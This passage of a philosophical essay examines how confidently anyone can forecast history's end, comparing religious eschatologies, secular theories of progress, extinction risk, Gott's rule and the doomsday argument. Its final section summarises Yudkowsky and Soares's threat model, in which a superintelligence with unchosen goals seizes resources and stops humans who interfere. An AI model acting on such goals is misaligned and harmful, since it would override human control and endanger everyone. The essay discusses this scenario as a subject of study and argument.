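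Choices about a singularity have the same structure. Suppose a government could help one coalition build superintelligence well ahead of everyone else. That might prevent the arms race Vinge feared, but it might also let the coalition lock in its own values. Assume helping is worth +100 if the arms race is the greater danger and −100 if lock-in is. Someone who thinks the arms race is 55 percent likely to be the greater danger gets an expected value of +10 and should help. Someone who can only put the probability between 30 and 70 percent gets an expected value anywhere from −40 to +40.

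One reply is that a rational person must settle on a single probability and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be correct. Two people with the same evidence could then reach opposite conclusions, each reasonable given their own probabilities. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, keeps the single probability but treats it as fragile, meaning that further evidence could easily change it. On that view, it is often sensible to investigate before acting, though a government facing a fast take-off might not have time.

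Greaves explores the alternative, in which a person keeps the whole range of probabilities. The rule they adopt then determines which acts are permissible. A liberal rule permits any act unless some other act does better at every probability in the range, so the government may either help the coalition or not. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no other act does better at any probability in the range, so it forbids both helping and not helping, even though the government must do one or the other. A third rule makes it indeterminate whether either act is permissible.

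Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, adopts the liberal rule, which philosophers call maximality, and finds that it conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend. If indirect effects are both overwhelmingly important and deeply uncertain, a donor may not even be obliged to prefer preventing malaria to granting wishes to sick children. This is a milder form of Bostrom's practical objection, because people may know a lot that is relevant about the distant future and still lack a decisive reason to choose one action over another. The wager in favour of trying does not help them, because they don't know which actions would make the future better.

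Longtermists can respond by looking for actions that seem good on nearly every view. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill accepts that his case depends on how convincing the concrete proposals are, and says he has not deeply vetted his own. One candidate is to postpone irreversible choices and aim for "viatopia", his term for a society from which many good futures remain possible. That would suit people who are unsure what to want, but such a society might need strong protection. Finnveden and colleagues note that some stability may be necessary to keep anyone from ever locking in bad values. An institution that provided this stability would have to be powerful enough to stop every would-be tyrant, and as resistant to drift and rebellion as a lasting tyranny.

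## What do religious and secular visions of history's end claim to know?

A society that locked in its values permanently would give history an endpoint, a state it never leaves. Religions foretold endpoints long before anyone thought of using automated police and digital copies to secure one. Philosophers later expected history to reach its end on earth without divine help. These visions differ in what they expect, how they claim to know it and how much they admit to not knowing. Some name a date, so we can check whether they came true.

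### A certain outcome on an unknown date

Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, is about as confident as a forecast can be. It teaches that Christ will return, the dead will rise, God will judge everyone, and a renewed creation will last for ever. Christians base this on their belief that God has promised it and can do what he promises, not on trends.

The belief has much the same logic as Yudkowsky's forecast that Kasparov will win. A believer can't predict what God will do next, but knows God's aim and trusts his skill, and so is certain of the result, however strange the events that lead to it. This reasoning depends on knowing the aim, which Christians take from revelation, and people who make forecasts about a superintelligence have no such source.

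In Mark's Gospel, Jesus says that only the Father knows the day or hour of the end, not the angels or even the Son. Two verses earlier, he says that "this generation" will not pass away before all these things happen, a statement interpreters have long debated. The Gospel describes what will follow but not when, which is the reverse of Vinge's position on the singularity.

Many Christians calculated a date for the end of the world. Early in the third century, Hippolytus of Rome reasoned that the world would last 6,000 years, a thousand for each day of creation, and that Christ was born 5,500 years into it. That put the end at about AD 500, nearly three centuries in the future. He may have wanted to calm people who expected it at any moment.

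Augustine, the North African bishop whose views shaped Western Christianity, told people to stop calculating when the world would end, and he also opposed those who expected a golden age on earth. The Book of Revelation describes a thousand years in which Satan is bound and the martyrs reign with Christ. Some Christians expected this to be a future earthly kingdom with banquets. Augustine had once found a more spiritual version of the idea tolerable, but in *The City of God*, finished in the 420s, he argued that the thousand years were the present age of the Church.

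Augustine's best argument is in a letter of about 419 to a bishop named Hesychius, who thought the signs pointed to an early end. Augustine imagines three servants waiting for their master. One says he will come soon, another says he will come late, and the third admits that he doesn't know. If the first is wrong, people may lose faith that the master will come at all. If the second is wrong, they will be pleasantly surprised. The third can't be wrong, and Augustine sides with him. This is shrewd advice for a church, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the end will come.

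The dates that people did name have all passed. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, took the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel to mean years and counted from 457 BC. His followers settled on 22 October 1844, and tens of thousands of them waited for Christ that day. Some of them later concluded that the date was right but that it marked Christ's entry into the innermost part of a sanctuary in heaven, not his return to earth. The Seventh-day Adventist Church still teaches this revised claim, which, unlike the original prediction, nobody on earth can check.

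Islam also combines a certain outcome with an unknown date. The Qur'an says that only God knows when the Hour will come, and that it will come suddenly. In a well-known report, the angel Gabriel asks Muhammad about the Hour. Muhammad replies that the one questioned knows no more than the questioner, but he gives signs of its approach. One is that barefoot, destitute shepherds will compete in putting up tall buildings, which people now often link to the Gulf's skyscrapers. With no time limit, a sign like that has a good chance of appearing eventually. Another traditional sign, the sun rising in the west, is a much riskier forecast. Like Vinge's symptoms, both kinds of sign concern the time before the end, so even if every sign appeared, that wouldn't test what Islam teaches about the life to come.

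Neither Islam nor Christianity claims that people can imagine the life to come. The Qur'an says no soul knows what delights lie hidden for it, and Paul tells the Corinthians that no eye has seen what God has prepared. The believer therefore expects delights without being able to imagine them, much like Bostrom's forecaster of a pleasure-filled universe.

### Cycles with no last day

Hindu and Buddhist traditions mostly have no final state of the world. In the Hindu scheme of the Puranas, four ages, each less virtuous than the last, add up to 4.32 million years. A thousand of these cycles make one day in the life of the god Brahma, or 4.32 billion years. That is close to the age of the Earth, though the astronomer Carl Sagan was surely right to call such agreement accidental. The present age, the Kali Yuga, is the worst and shortest of the four. By the traditional reckoning it began in 3102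 BC and lasts 432,000 years, so about 427,000 remain. Then a saviour, Kalki, destroys the wicked and the best age returns.

The Buddha described the length of an aeon by comparison, without giving a figure. If a man stroked a mountain of solid rock, miles high, with a fine cloth once every hundred years, the mountain would wear away before the aeon ended. In one early text, the human lifespan shrinks from 80,000 years to ten as morals decay, then climbs back to 80,000, when the next Buddha appears. The cycle of rebirth continues even though individuals can escape it.

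Records of earlier cycles should make a cyclical history easier to forecast than one that happens only once, but nobody has such records, only the testimony of sages who claimed to remember or perceive those cycles. When Buddhists made forecasts with nearer dates, the same thing happened as with the Christian ones. In an early text, the Buddha says that his true teaching will survive for only 500 years. After that period had passed, later writers extended it to 1,000, 1,500 and eventually 5,000 years. In Japan, many people believed that the final age of decline had begun in 1052.

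### The Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, tried to derive a Christian endpoint from evolution. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter has formed ever more complex structures, from molecules to cells to brains, and that consciousness has deepened along with this complexity. He extended the trend to humanity as a whole. Humans have spread across a planet with a limited surface and can't keep moving apart, so their minds press together into a layer of shared thought, the noosphere. He expected the noosphere to converge eventually on a single centre, the Omega Point, where persons unite without losing their individuality. Teilhard thought that Omega must already exist to draw the process on, and he identified it with Christ.

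He was sure that humanity would get there, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly", because he could not believe that evolution would fail after coming so far. He was less sure how it would happen. Evil might fade as the end approached, or it might grow until humanity split in two.

The trend alone can't support Teilhard's forecast. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, quotes the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley's 1888 warning that evolution constantly adapts organisms to their conditions, and that those conditions determine whether the change goes "upward or downward". Tapeworms, for example, have no gut, though their ancestors did. The forecast rests on Teilhard's faith, and a reader who doesn't share it has only an extrapolation from the trend.

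The physicist Frank Tipler tried to replace the faith with cosmology. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he assumed that the universe will stop expanding and collapse. If the collapse is uneven in the right way, the energy that life can draw on grows without limit. It has to grow faster than the temperature, because erasing a bit costs more energy in a hotter place. Minds could then think faster and faster. Suppose one thought takes a second, the next half a second, the next a quarter:

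$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 2.$$

If a mind could have infinitely many thoughts in two seconds, a universe with a finite lifespan could contain an eternal life. Tipler expected beings near the end of the universe to have enough computing power to resurrect everyone who had ever lived by emulating them.

Tipler's eschatology is unusual because physicists could test its predictions. He said that the universe had to collapse, and he predicted a mass of 220 GeV, give or take 20, for the Higgs boson, which nobody had yet detected. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and in 2012 physicists found the Higgs at 125 GeV. Tipler replied that future life would halt the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter on a vast scale. Deutsch had used a similar argument about the colour of the Sun to show that such things are hard to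 foresee, but Tipler used his to keep his forecast, which meant assuming that life will act because the Omega Point requires it.

### Final stages without God

Hughes traces one line of belief in inevitable progress from the Enlightenment, through the French philosopher Auguste Comte and Marx, to the claim that history ended in democratic capitalism. In the 1830s Comte announced a law of three stages. People first explain events by gods, then by abstract essences, and in the final, "positive" stage they stop looking for ultimate causes and look for regular laws instead. His evidence was the history of the sciences. He thought the simpler sciences had passed through the stages first, with astronomy early and the study of society last.

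Comte claimed to know the final stage in detail, and later designed a Religion of Humanity for it, with a calendar, sacraments and a priesthood. He was also sure about the limits of knowledge. In 1835 he wrote that people would never find out the chemical composition of the stars, but within thirty years astronomers were working it out from lines in the spectrum of starlight. The goldfish argument is also a claim about what people will never know, so Comte's mistake is a reason to be cautious about it.

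Marx scorned detailed plans for future societies. In 1873 he told a critic that he had no wish to write recipes for the cook-shops of the future. He predicted a classless society in which people contribute what they can and receive what they need, but said little more about it, though an early manuscript describes people hunting in the morning and criticising after dinner. His collaborator Friedrich Engels gave a reason for this reticence when he discussed sex and marriage under communism. A generation that had grown up free, he wrote, would make its own practices and care very little what anyone now thought they should be. This is fairly close to Vinge's position. Marx and Engels thought they could see the transition coming, but that people whose thinking it had changed would decide how to live afterward.

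The transition itself followed, they thought, from how capitalism works. One part of the argument concerns the rate of profit,

$$r = \frac{s}{c + v},$$

where *c* is spending on machines and materials, *v* is spending on wages, and *s* is the surplus that workers produce beyond their wages. If all three are 100, the rate is 50 percent. Competition drives owners to buy more machines, and if *c* rises to 400 while the rest stays the same, the rate falls to 20 percent. Marx concluded that profits tend to fall and crises to worsen. He knew the weak point, that machines also get cheaper and make each worker more productive, and he listed such effects as counteracting tendencies without showing that they must lose. In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay constant, a technique that owners adopt because it cuts their costs can't lower the general rate of profit.

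Marx predicted some things well, including recurring crises and the growth of giant firms. But the revolutions came in Russia and China, which were mostly peasant countries, while wages in industrial countries rose. No state that called itself Marxist reached the classless society. It is unclear whether that society would be an endpoint, since Marx wrote in 1859 that capitalism would close only the "prehistory" of human society.

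The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (1989), in *Have we reached the end of history?*, suggested that Western liberal democracy might be "the final form of human government". He took the idea of a final stage from the philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who in the 1930s dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia. Kojève knew that wars had continued since then, but he thought nobody would find a better principle than equal freedom, so it would eventually prevail, as Prospect (2026) explains in an interview with Fukuyama. Fukuyama named two forces that push societies towards liberal democracy. Science makes them modernise their economies, and people's wish for recognition makes them demand equal rights. He didn't say when any particular country would get there, and he wrote that the end of history would be "a very sad time", with nothing left that called for daring or idealism.

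Fukuyama's essay currently looks poor as a forecast about governments. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. The share of people living in liberal democracies fell from 17 percent in 2005 to 7 percent in 2025, and the average person now has about as much democracy as in 1978, eleven years before the essay. The decline is smaller when countries are weighted equally instead of by population, with the average country back to its 1995 level.

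Fukuyama could answer that he was writing about ideas, and the same report gives him some support. About 74 percent of people live in autocracies, but only 28 percent live in closed ones, so nearly half of humanity lives under rulers who hold multiparty elections they don't intend to lose. That these rulers keep up the pretense suggests that the democratic principle still has no equally respectable rival. It also shows how hard the thesis is to refute. In The Independent's *The end of history?* (1999), Fukuyama dismissed countries standing outside the process, such as Serbia and Iran, as serious counterarguments because he had only claimed that the most advanced countries would end up democratic. He could not use that defense against Nord and colleagues' finding that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

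Fukuyama has partly accepted this. He told Prospect that people who grow up under liberal government forget what the alternative is like, try it, and have to learn again, so the end of history may be "a sort of cyclical thing". If societies keep leaving liberal government, it is not an endpoint, and Fukuyama's history looks more like the Hindu one with much shorter cycles.

### Why history needs science to stop

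In 1999 Fukuyama made a larger concession. He said that only one of his hundreds of critics had found the true weakness in his argument, which was that history can't end until science does, because science drives it. His argument had also relied on human nature staying the same. He thought regimes that tried to create a new kind of human being had failed because people resisted, and liberal democracy had won because it suited people as they are. If biotechnology can change what people are, some other order might suit them better. Human history would then end, and "a new, post-human history" would begin.

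According to The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, the biologist E. O. Wilson expected a moral argument to limit humanity to gene therapy and minor enhancement. So far he has been mostly right. Writing a quarter of a century later in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker could name only three gene-edited babies.

But in that interview Fukuyama no longer based the argument on genes. He said that any technology has large social effects, so political forms can stay the same only if technology does. He also said that liberalism and democracy assume that people are equal, and would be in trouble if there were several kinds of people. When asked what AI would bring, he compared the question to asking Thomas Edison about all the future uses of electricity. His view had become close to Vinge's mild claim.

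The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that science would stop fairly soon. He thought progress undermines itself, because people strive when life is insecure and progress makes it secure, so each generation cares less about mastering the world. He also thought the arts had thrown off so many rules that little was left to rebel against. In his view, some sciences, such as geography, have a limited subject and can be finished, while others, such as cosmology, will run into questions too remote or costly to pursue. Stent expected a leisured society like the Polynesia that European visitors had described, and saw the hippies around him in Berkeley as its first members. He took the extraordinary speed of progress as a reason to expect its end within a generation or two, whereas Vinge drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

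Stent's forecast failed first in his own field. He believed the great age of molecular genetics was over and only details remained, apart from a few large puzzles such as the brain. Within about ten years, biologists had learned to splice genes from one species into another and to read long stretches of DNA. Stent was a leading expert and still couldn't foresee these advances, much as Popper would have predicted.

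His premise about motives may hold up better than the one about science. Comfortable people might well lose interest in discovery, but that would no longer stop progress if machines unaffected by comfort made the discoveries.

### Löwith and Blumenberg

Religious and secular visions of history's end are similar enough to raise the suspicion that the later, secular ones are copies. The German philosopher Karl Löwith made the classic case for this in *Meaning in History* (1949). He argued that the Greeks saw the world as moving in an endless cycle, like the seasons, and that only Jews and Christians taught people to see history as a single story moving towards a fulfilment that gives it meaning. In his view, modern philosophers of history kept that story but removed God from it.

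Marx was Löwith's main example. In Löwith's reading, the proletariat corresponds to the chosen people, its last struggle with the bourgeoisie to the battle between Christ and Antichrist, and communism to the kingdom of God. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot, was an important link between biblical and modern views of history. He divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit, and his followers expected the third age to begin in 1260. Comte's three stages closely resemble Joachim's, with science in place of the Spirit.

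Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, attacked this account in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that Christian eschatology, in which God intervenes from outside history to end the world, is a different theory from progress, in which people slowly improve their own condition, even if both end well. He also objected to the word "secularisation", which had once meant the state's seizure of church property. To show that a modern idea was taken from Christianity, one would have to identify the idea, prove that it had belonged to Christianity and trace how it passed to modern thinkers, and he thought Löwith had only pointed to similarities.

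Blumenberg offered another origin for the idea of progress. Astronomers needed observations from many generations, which taught people to think of knowledge as a task that no single lifetime can complete. Writers in seventeenth-century France quarrelled over whether the moderns could equal the ancients, and decided that they could. Blumenberg argued that these modest ideas about particular fields grew into theories of all history because Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for, and people kept asking after they lost the belief that had answered the question. He called this replacement of an old answer with a new one "reoccupation". Löwith replied that he had never claimed Christian and modern hopes for the future were the same in substance, only that nobody would have had the modern hopes without the Christian ones.

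With that reply the two positions are not so far apart, since both allow that Christianity shaped the questions. Blumenberg's distinction seems more useful here because we can use it to ask whether a change comes from within history or from outside it. The intelligence explosion belongs with progress, since it grows out of research that people are already doing. But in Vinge's version greater minds then take control of history from humans, and to the people living through it, that would look very much like an intervention from outside.

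### Is the singularity a religious story?

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds that popular books about AI and robotics share three features with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the writers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect humans to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. His chief examples are Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci adds that almost all the AI writers reject the God of the Bible but use biblical themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority.

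Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, extends the case to transhumanism, the wider movement to improve human beings through technology. She shows how closely Moravec's future follows the old religious story. Robots first provide for humanity. Later they tire of humans and spread through space, until the whole universe has become a thinking entity and earthly life has lost its meaning. The Book of Revelation also has two stages, the thousand-year reign on earth and then a new heaven and a new earth. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner also finds distinct stages when he compares the singularity with popular Christian beliefs about the end, though he considers the two views profoundly different in other ways.

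Critics still compare hopes and fears about AI to religious ones. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sees a religious dream in the belief of today's technologists that technology will repair a broken world, a mortal body and a confined mind. The essay also likens fears of superintelligence to the war of Gog and Magog, the last great trial before the messiah comes. SSRC's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) points to the creed-like "we believe" in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who looks to AI for help in "becoming fully human".

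The charge fits some versions of the singularity much better than others. Tirosh-Samuelson herself treats the part of the movement interested in practical enhancement as straightforwardly secular, and finds the religious themes in the part that hopes for immortality inside computers. Vinge did not promise immortality. The table compares the writers on Geraci's three features and two others.

| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Vinge |
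|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about the present | Evil powers rule the world | Bodies die and brains are slow | None that the argument needs |
| New world | God's kingdom | A life of minds in computers | A posthuman era |
| New bodies | Purified and immortal | Software, with any body it likes | Possible for some |
| Good ending | Certain for the righteous | Expected | In doubt, since humans may die out |
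| Knowledge of what follows | Revealed | Read off trends | Mostly denied |

"Apocalypse" is Greek for an unveiling. Its writer claims to have seen what is coming and describes it in detail, down to the measurements of the heavenly city. Vinge, by contrast, claimed that people cannot see what lies beyond the singularity. The closest religious parallel to his claim, if there is one, is the theological tradition which holds that people can say only what God is not. Vinge ended his 1993 essay by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson, who used the word "God" for a mind that has grown "beyond the scale of our comprehension".

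Vinge is still open to a different complaint, which Sandberg made about closing a discussion with "we cannot predict anything". Sandberg objected that this stops people from inquiring further, as "It is the Will of God" does for believers. He also feared that people would start to see the singularity as destiny and feel helpless before it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to theologians, who have inquired into the will of God at length, but the habit it describes is real. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what follows the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

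In his 2010 talk, Vinge said that journalists and friends kept asking whether the singularity was just a "Rapture of the Nerds", a reference to the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. He answered with a scenario he called Digital Gaia, in which networked sensors and processors fill every object until the environment itself is intelligent. Vinge said that if this resembles a religion, it is animism, the belief that spirits live in rocks and rivers. He said extreme virtual reality resembled yet another religion. He saw "religious analogies in all directions" because he thought technology had reached the deepest questions about mind.

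### Resemblance and truth

Kurzweil's future still looks like the Christian one, but Vinge's answer shows that such a resemblance is only weak evidence against a forecast. Religions have described so many kinds of mind and so many fates for the world that almost any large change will look like one of them. Suppose that 90 percent of true forecasts about superhuman minds resemble some religious belief, and 95 percent of false ones do. Someone who gave a forecast a 50 percent chance of being true should lower that to 49 percent after noticing the resemblance.

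The origin of an idea is also weak evidence about whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for harmony in the planets' orbits because he thought God had put it there, and his laws of planetary motion still describe those orbits well. Even if Löwith was right about where the idea of progress came from, people might still be progressing.

A religious motive can weaken testimony. If people expect to live for ever in a computer because they are afraid of dying, their confidence is poor evidence that it will happen, and others should look only at their arguments. Whether fear of death drives the forecasts is partly an empirical question. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters don't tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths, which is evidence against that explanation. But their data cover predictions of when the technology will arrive, and wishful thinking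 may distort beliefs about what comes next even more.

Hughes, himself a transhumanist, makes the charge more precisely. He lists four biases that movements expecting a perfect world have shown throughout history: certainty of utopia, certainty of doom, fatalism about whether human effort matters, and faith that particular people or acts will save everyone. He finds certainty of utopia and fatalism in Kurzweil's followers. He finds certainty of doom and fatalism in the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who was sure that the machines would bring mass death. He finds the faith in saviors among some supporters of Yudkowsky's institute, who believe their own work on friendly AI will avert the apocalypse. A reader can check any forecast, religious or not, for these biases and correct for them, but finding them doesn't show whether machines will surpass people.

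How people respond when a predicted date passes is a better sign of a religious attitude. If nothing that fits Vinge's description has happened by the end of 2030, his followers could admit that he was wrong or decide, as the Adventists did, that it happened where few could see it. Augustine avoided the problem by saying that the thousand years had already begun. Altman's statement that the singularity is already here, on a smooth curve with no decisive moment, is convenient in a similar way, since no date can now refute it. But Altman's claim is about machines, whose abilities anyone can test.

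## Is extinction easier to foresee than survival?

In nearly all religious and secular visions of the end of history, somebody remains to live in the final state. The idea of human extinction, in which nobody remains, is surprisingly recent.

### From apocalypse to extinction

Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, finds that in ancient stories about the end of the world, something of value always outlives the catastrophe, in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation. None of them describes a universe that carries on without people. Another essay by Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse, which gives people "a sense of an ending", from extinction, which is "the ending of sense".

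Philosophers had long assumed that nature eventually realises every genuine possibility, so a species that died out would one day return. Fossils alone therefore did not give people the idea of permanent extinction. In the late seventeenth century Robert Hooke proposed that earthquakes had wiped out whole species, and soon afterwards Edmond Halley suggested that a comet could destroy all living things. Both still assumed that humanity would come back. Hooke imagined an earlier civilisation, perhaps more learned than his own, that had vanished in such a disaster. In the nineteenth century the geologist Charles Lyell thought the iguanodon might reappear in the woods. He gave up this view in the late 1850s, when he wrote in a private notebook that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals".

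Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man* had already described a plague that kills humanity while the rest of nature goes on as before. But according to *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025), most people in the West also believed this was impossible because extinction was not part of God's plan. So for centuries, educated people were sure that humanity could not go extinct, largely because they thought it would be wrong for that to happen.

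### Would replacement by posthumans count?

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, says *Homo sapiens* could go extinct either by dying out and leaving nothing behind or by changing so much that it no longer counts as the same species. Torres points out that many futurists use "humanity" more broadly, to include any successors, even wholly artificial ones. Some add that the successors must have a moral status like ours. On the broad definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear this century without human extinction, if it left such successors. Torres prefers to limit "humanity" to *Homo sapiens* and calls people who would welcome its replacement "pro-extinctionist". Two people who both say they oppose human extinction may therefore disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* should be replaced.

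The choice of definition also changes what a forecaster has to predict. Mammal species last about two million years on average, so it is safe to forecast that *Homo sapiens* will eventually end, one way or another. It is much harder to say whether anybody will come after, and harder still to say whether those successors would be worth having. Bostrom doesn't count the end of *Homo sapiens* as a disaster if new intelligent beings carry on what people valued, but a forecaster can't apply that test without knowing what posthumans would be like.

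Torres distinguishes between going extinct and being extinct. Going extinct is a process that could have many different causes and take anywhere from an afternoon to ten thousand years. Being extinct is the only final state that a forecaster can describe completely, at least as far as humans are concerned.

### A risk that needs to succeed only once

Humanity has to get through every century to survive, so failing in just one would mean extinction. Pierre-Simon Laplace saw this in 1796, when he noted that a comet collision was unlikely at any given time but that the probability would accumulate over long periods.

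The chance of surviving several centuries is the product of the chances of surviving each one, as it was for MacAskill's regime that tries to secure itself for ever. The table starts with a 10 percent risk of extinction in the first century and compares three possibilities for the risk in later centuries.

| Risk in successive centuries | Alive after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years | For ever |
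|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the number of the century) | 74% | 59% | 37% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Any constant risk, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. A risk that falls too slowly does the same, as in the middle row, though humanity would still have a fair chance of surviving a million years.

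Bostrom gives several reasons why the risk might fall fast enough. If people survive the creation of a superintelligence, it could plan far better than they can. Colonies around other stars would not all perish in one accident. And if people survive the discovery of every dangerous technology, no later discovery can kill them. Of these, colonies seem the most dependable protection against asteroids and plagues, but they would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence, which could travel as far as the colonists.

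The arithmetic supports a forecast of extinction only if something keeps the risk from falling, and even then it doesn't give a date. Humanity would last a thousand years on average at a risk of 10 percent a century, and two million years at the rate typical of mammals, about 0.005 percent a century.

A person's death is just as certain, and insurers can predict quite accurately how many 60-year-olds will die next year because they have records of millions of deaths. There are no such records for humanity, which can die only once. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) observes that humanity has seemed immortal so far because people die at different times and leave children behind. The paper's economic model suggests that a forecast of extinction can affect whether it comes true. Having children can offset some of the impatience people feel because they will die, but not if everyone may die at once.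 People who expect extinction therefore have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

### Gott's rule

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last (Gott, 1997, *A grim reckoning*). He reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50 percent chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. In that case, it would stand for between two years and eight months more, if three-quarters of its life had passed, and 24 years more, if only a quarter had. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

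In general, if something has lasted for a time *t* and the observer arrives at a random moment, the rule gives the chance that it will last at least *Y* times as long again as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+Y}.$$

There is a 2.5 percent chance that the future will be more than 39 times as long as the past, and a 97.5 percent chance that it will be more than 1/39 as long. The chance that it will fall between these limits is therefore 95 percent. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so Gott concluded that it would probably last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

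The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the usual derivations of this rule are wrong. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that Gott declined and that all six dogs died before reaching twice their age, so Caves would have won every bet.

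About half the dogs in a random sample are in the first half of their lives. It doesn't follow that a twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24, because once we know its age, we have to judge its chances by how long dogs usually live. Gott's *Space Longevity* reports that his rule succeeded for 94.55 percent of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. Caves would expect that success rate, since Gott chose the leaders without regard to how long they had already served. It doesn't make the rule reliable for a president who took office yesterday and has a four-year term.

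Caves allows the rule only where nobody can identify any relevant timescale. Gott similarly recommends it for cases without actuarial data, and warns against using it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Humanity does have relevant timescales. For natural dangers, one comes from how long other mammal species have lasted. For dangers that people have created, the relevant period began with nuclear weapons in 1945, or has yet to begin, and 200,000 years without such weapons are very little evidence of how long people can live with them.

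### The doomsday argument

Gott's method gives a much shorter range if we apply it to births instead of years. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If a person alive today is equally likely to hold any place in the order of all human births, there is a 95 percent chance that between 2.6 billion and 3.9 trillion people are still to be born. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take between 20 and 30,000 years.

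The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the argument from birth order, which philosophers call the doomsday argument. It uses a person's place in the order of human births to update their earlier estimate of how many people will ever live. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that humanity will end after 200 billion births and a 99 percent chance that it will reach 200 trillion. If *N* people ever live, the chance of having any particular place is 1/*N*, so being roughly number 100 billion is a thousand times more probable in the short history than in the long one. They should then raise their estimate of the chance of the short history from 1 percent to 91 percent.

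Critics have asked why anyone should count as a random member of everyone ever born rather than of some other group. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, denies that the assumption of uniformity applies to people ranked by birth or to their ideas, and concludes that the argument has no predictive power. Nobody had thought of the argument before the later twentieth century, so the people who worry about it are hardly a random sample of everyone ever born. They might instead consider themselves random members of the group that has heard of it, and predict that this group will disappear soon, which could happen because people lose interest in the argument.

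*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument with a comparison to latitude. Someone who knows how many people in their country were born further south than they were can guess how many were born further north, and can do the same for the whole world. The two answers differ but don't contradict each other, because they are about different groups. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, agree that the problem is only apparent, provided the group is at least as large as the one the question is about. Broader groups have more past members and so allow longer futures.

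This defence saves the argument by limiting what it can predict. If the group is *Homo sapiens*, a short future for the group may mean only that posthumans replace it. The argument can rule out posthumans only if the group includes them. Gott includes them when he puts a question to anyone who expects our lineage to last a billion years through intelligent machines: "Why am I not an intelligent machine?" If nearly all members of the lineage will be machines, being one of the few humans is surprising, but only if one might have been a machine, and nobody has found a way to test that premise.

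Statisticians also dispute the factor 1/*N* itself. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) uses everything a person remembers and considers only how probable it is that somebody with exactly those memories exists. Knowing one's birth rank then only rules out totals smaller than that rank. One objection to keeping the factor is that the last survivor of a catastrophe could run the argument backwards and infer that few people had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference, but say that a real survivor would know far too much about the past for it to matter. They keep the factor because without it, people would conclude from their own existence, before looking through a telescope, that the universe is full of life.

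Both sides have drawbacks, and no observation seems likely to settle which is right. In the example above, the disputed factor alone raises the probability of an early end from 1 percent to 91 percent, and a factor this uncertain can't justify so large an increase.

### Is the outcome of superintelligence an easy call?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue, without using statistics of this kind, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's companion site, explains that their story of how this might happen is not a prediction. Each turn in the story is hard to predict, and the chance of any one detailed path is tiny. But the outcome can be more predictable than the pathway, "because many paths lead to the same destination".

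In outline, their reasoning is:

1. Engineers train AI systems and do not write their goals, so a superintelligence will end up wanting things that nobody chose.
2. Hardly any of those things would be best achieved by keeping humans alive and free.
3. A superintelligence would be able to take the energy and materials that humans need, and to stop anyone who interfered.
4. So humans would die, whatever the details.

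Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of human extinction is like a chess player's forecast that he will lose to Kasparov, which he can make without predicting Kasparov's moves. If the forecast is right, people can already know the most important fact about the aftermath, and the strong event horizon thesis is false. The forecast is also a conditional prediction in Popper's sense, because it applies only if someone builds a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to persuade governments to prevent that.

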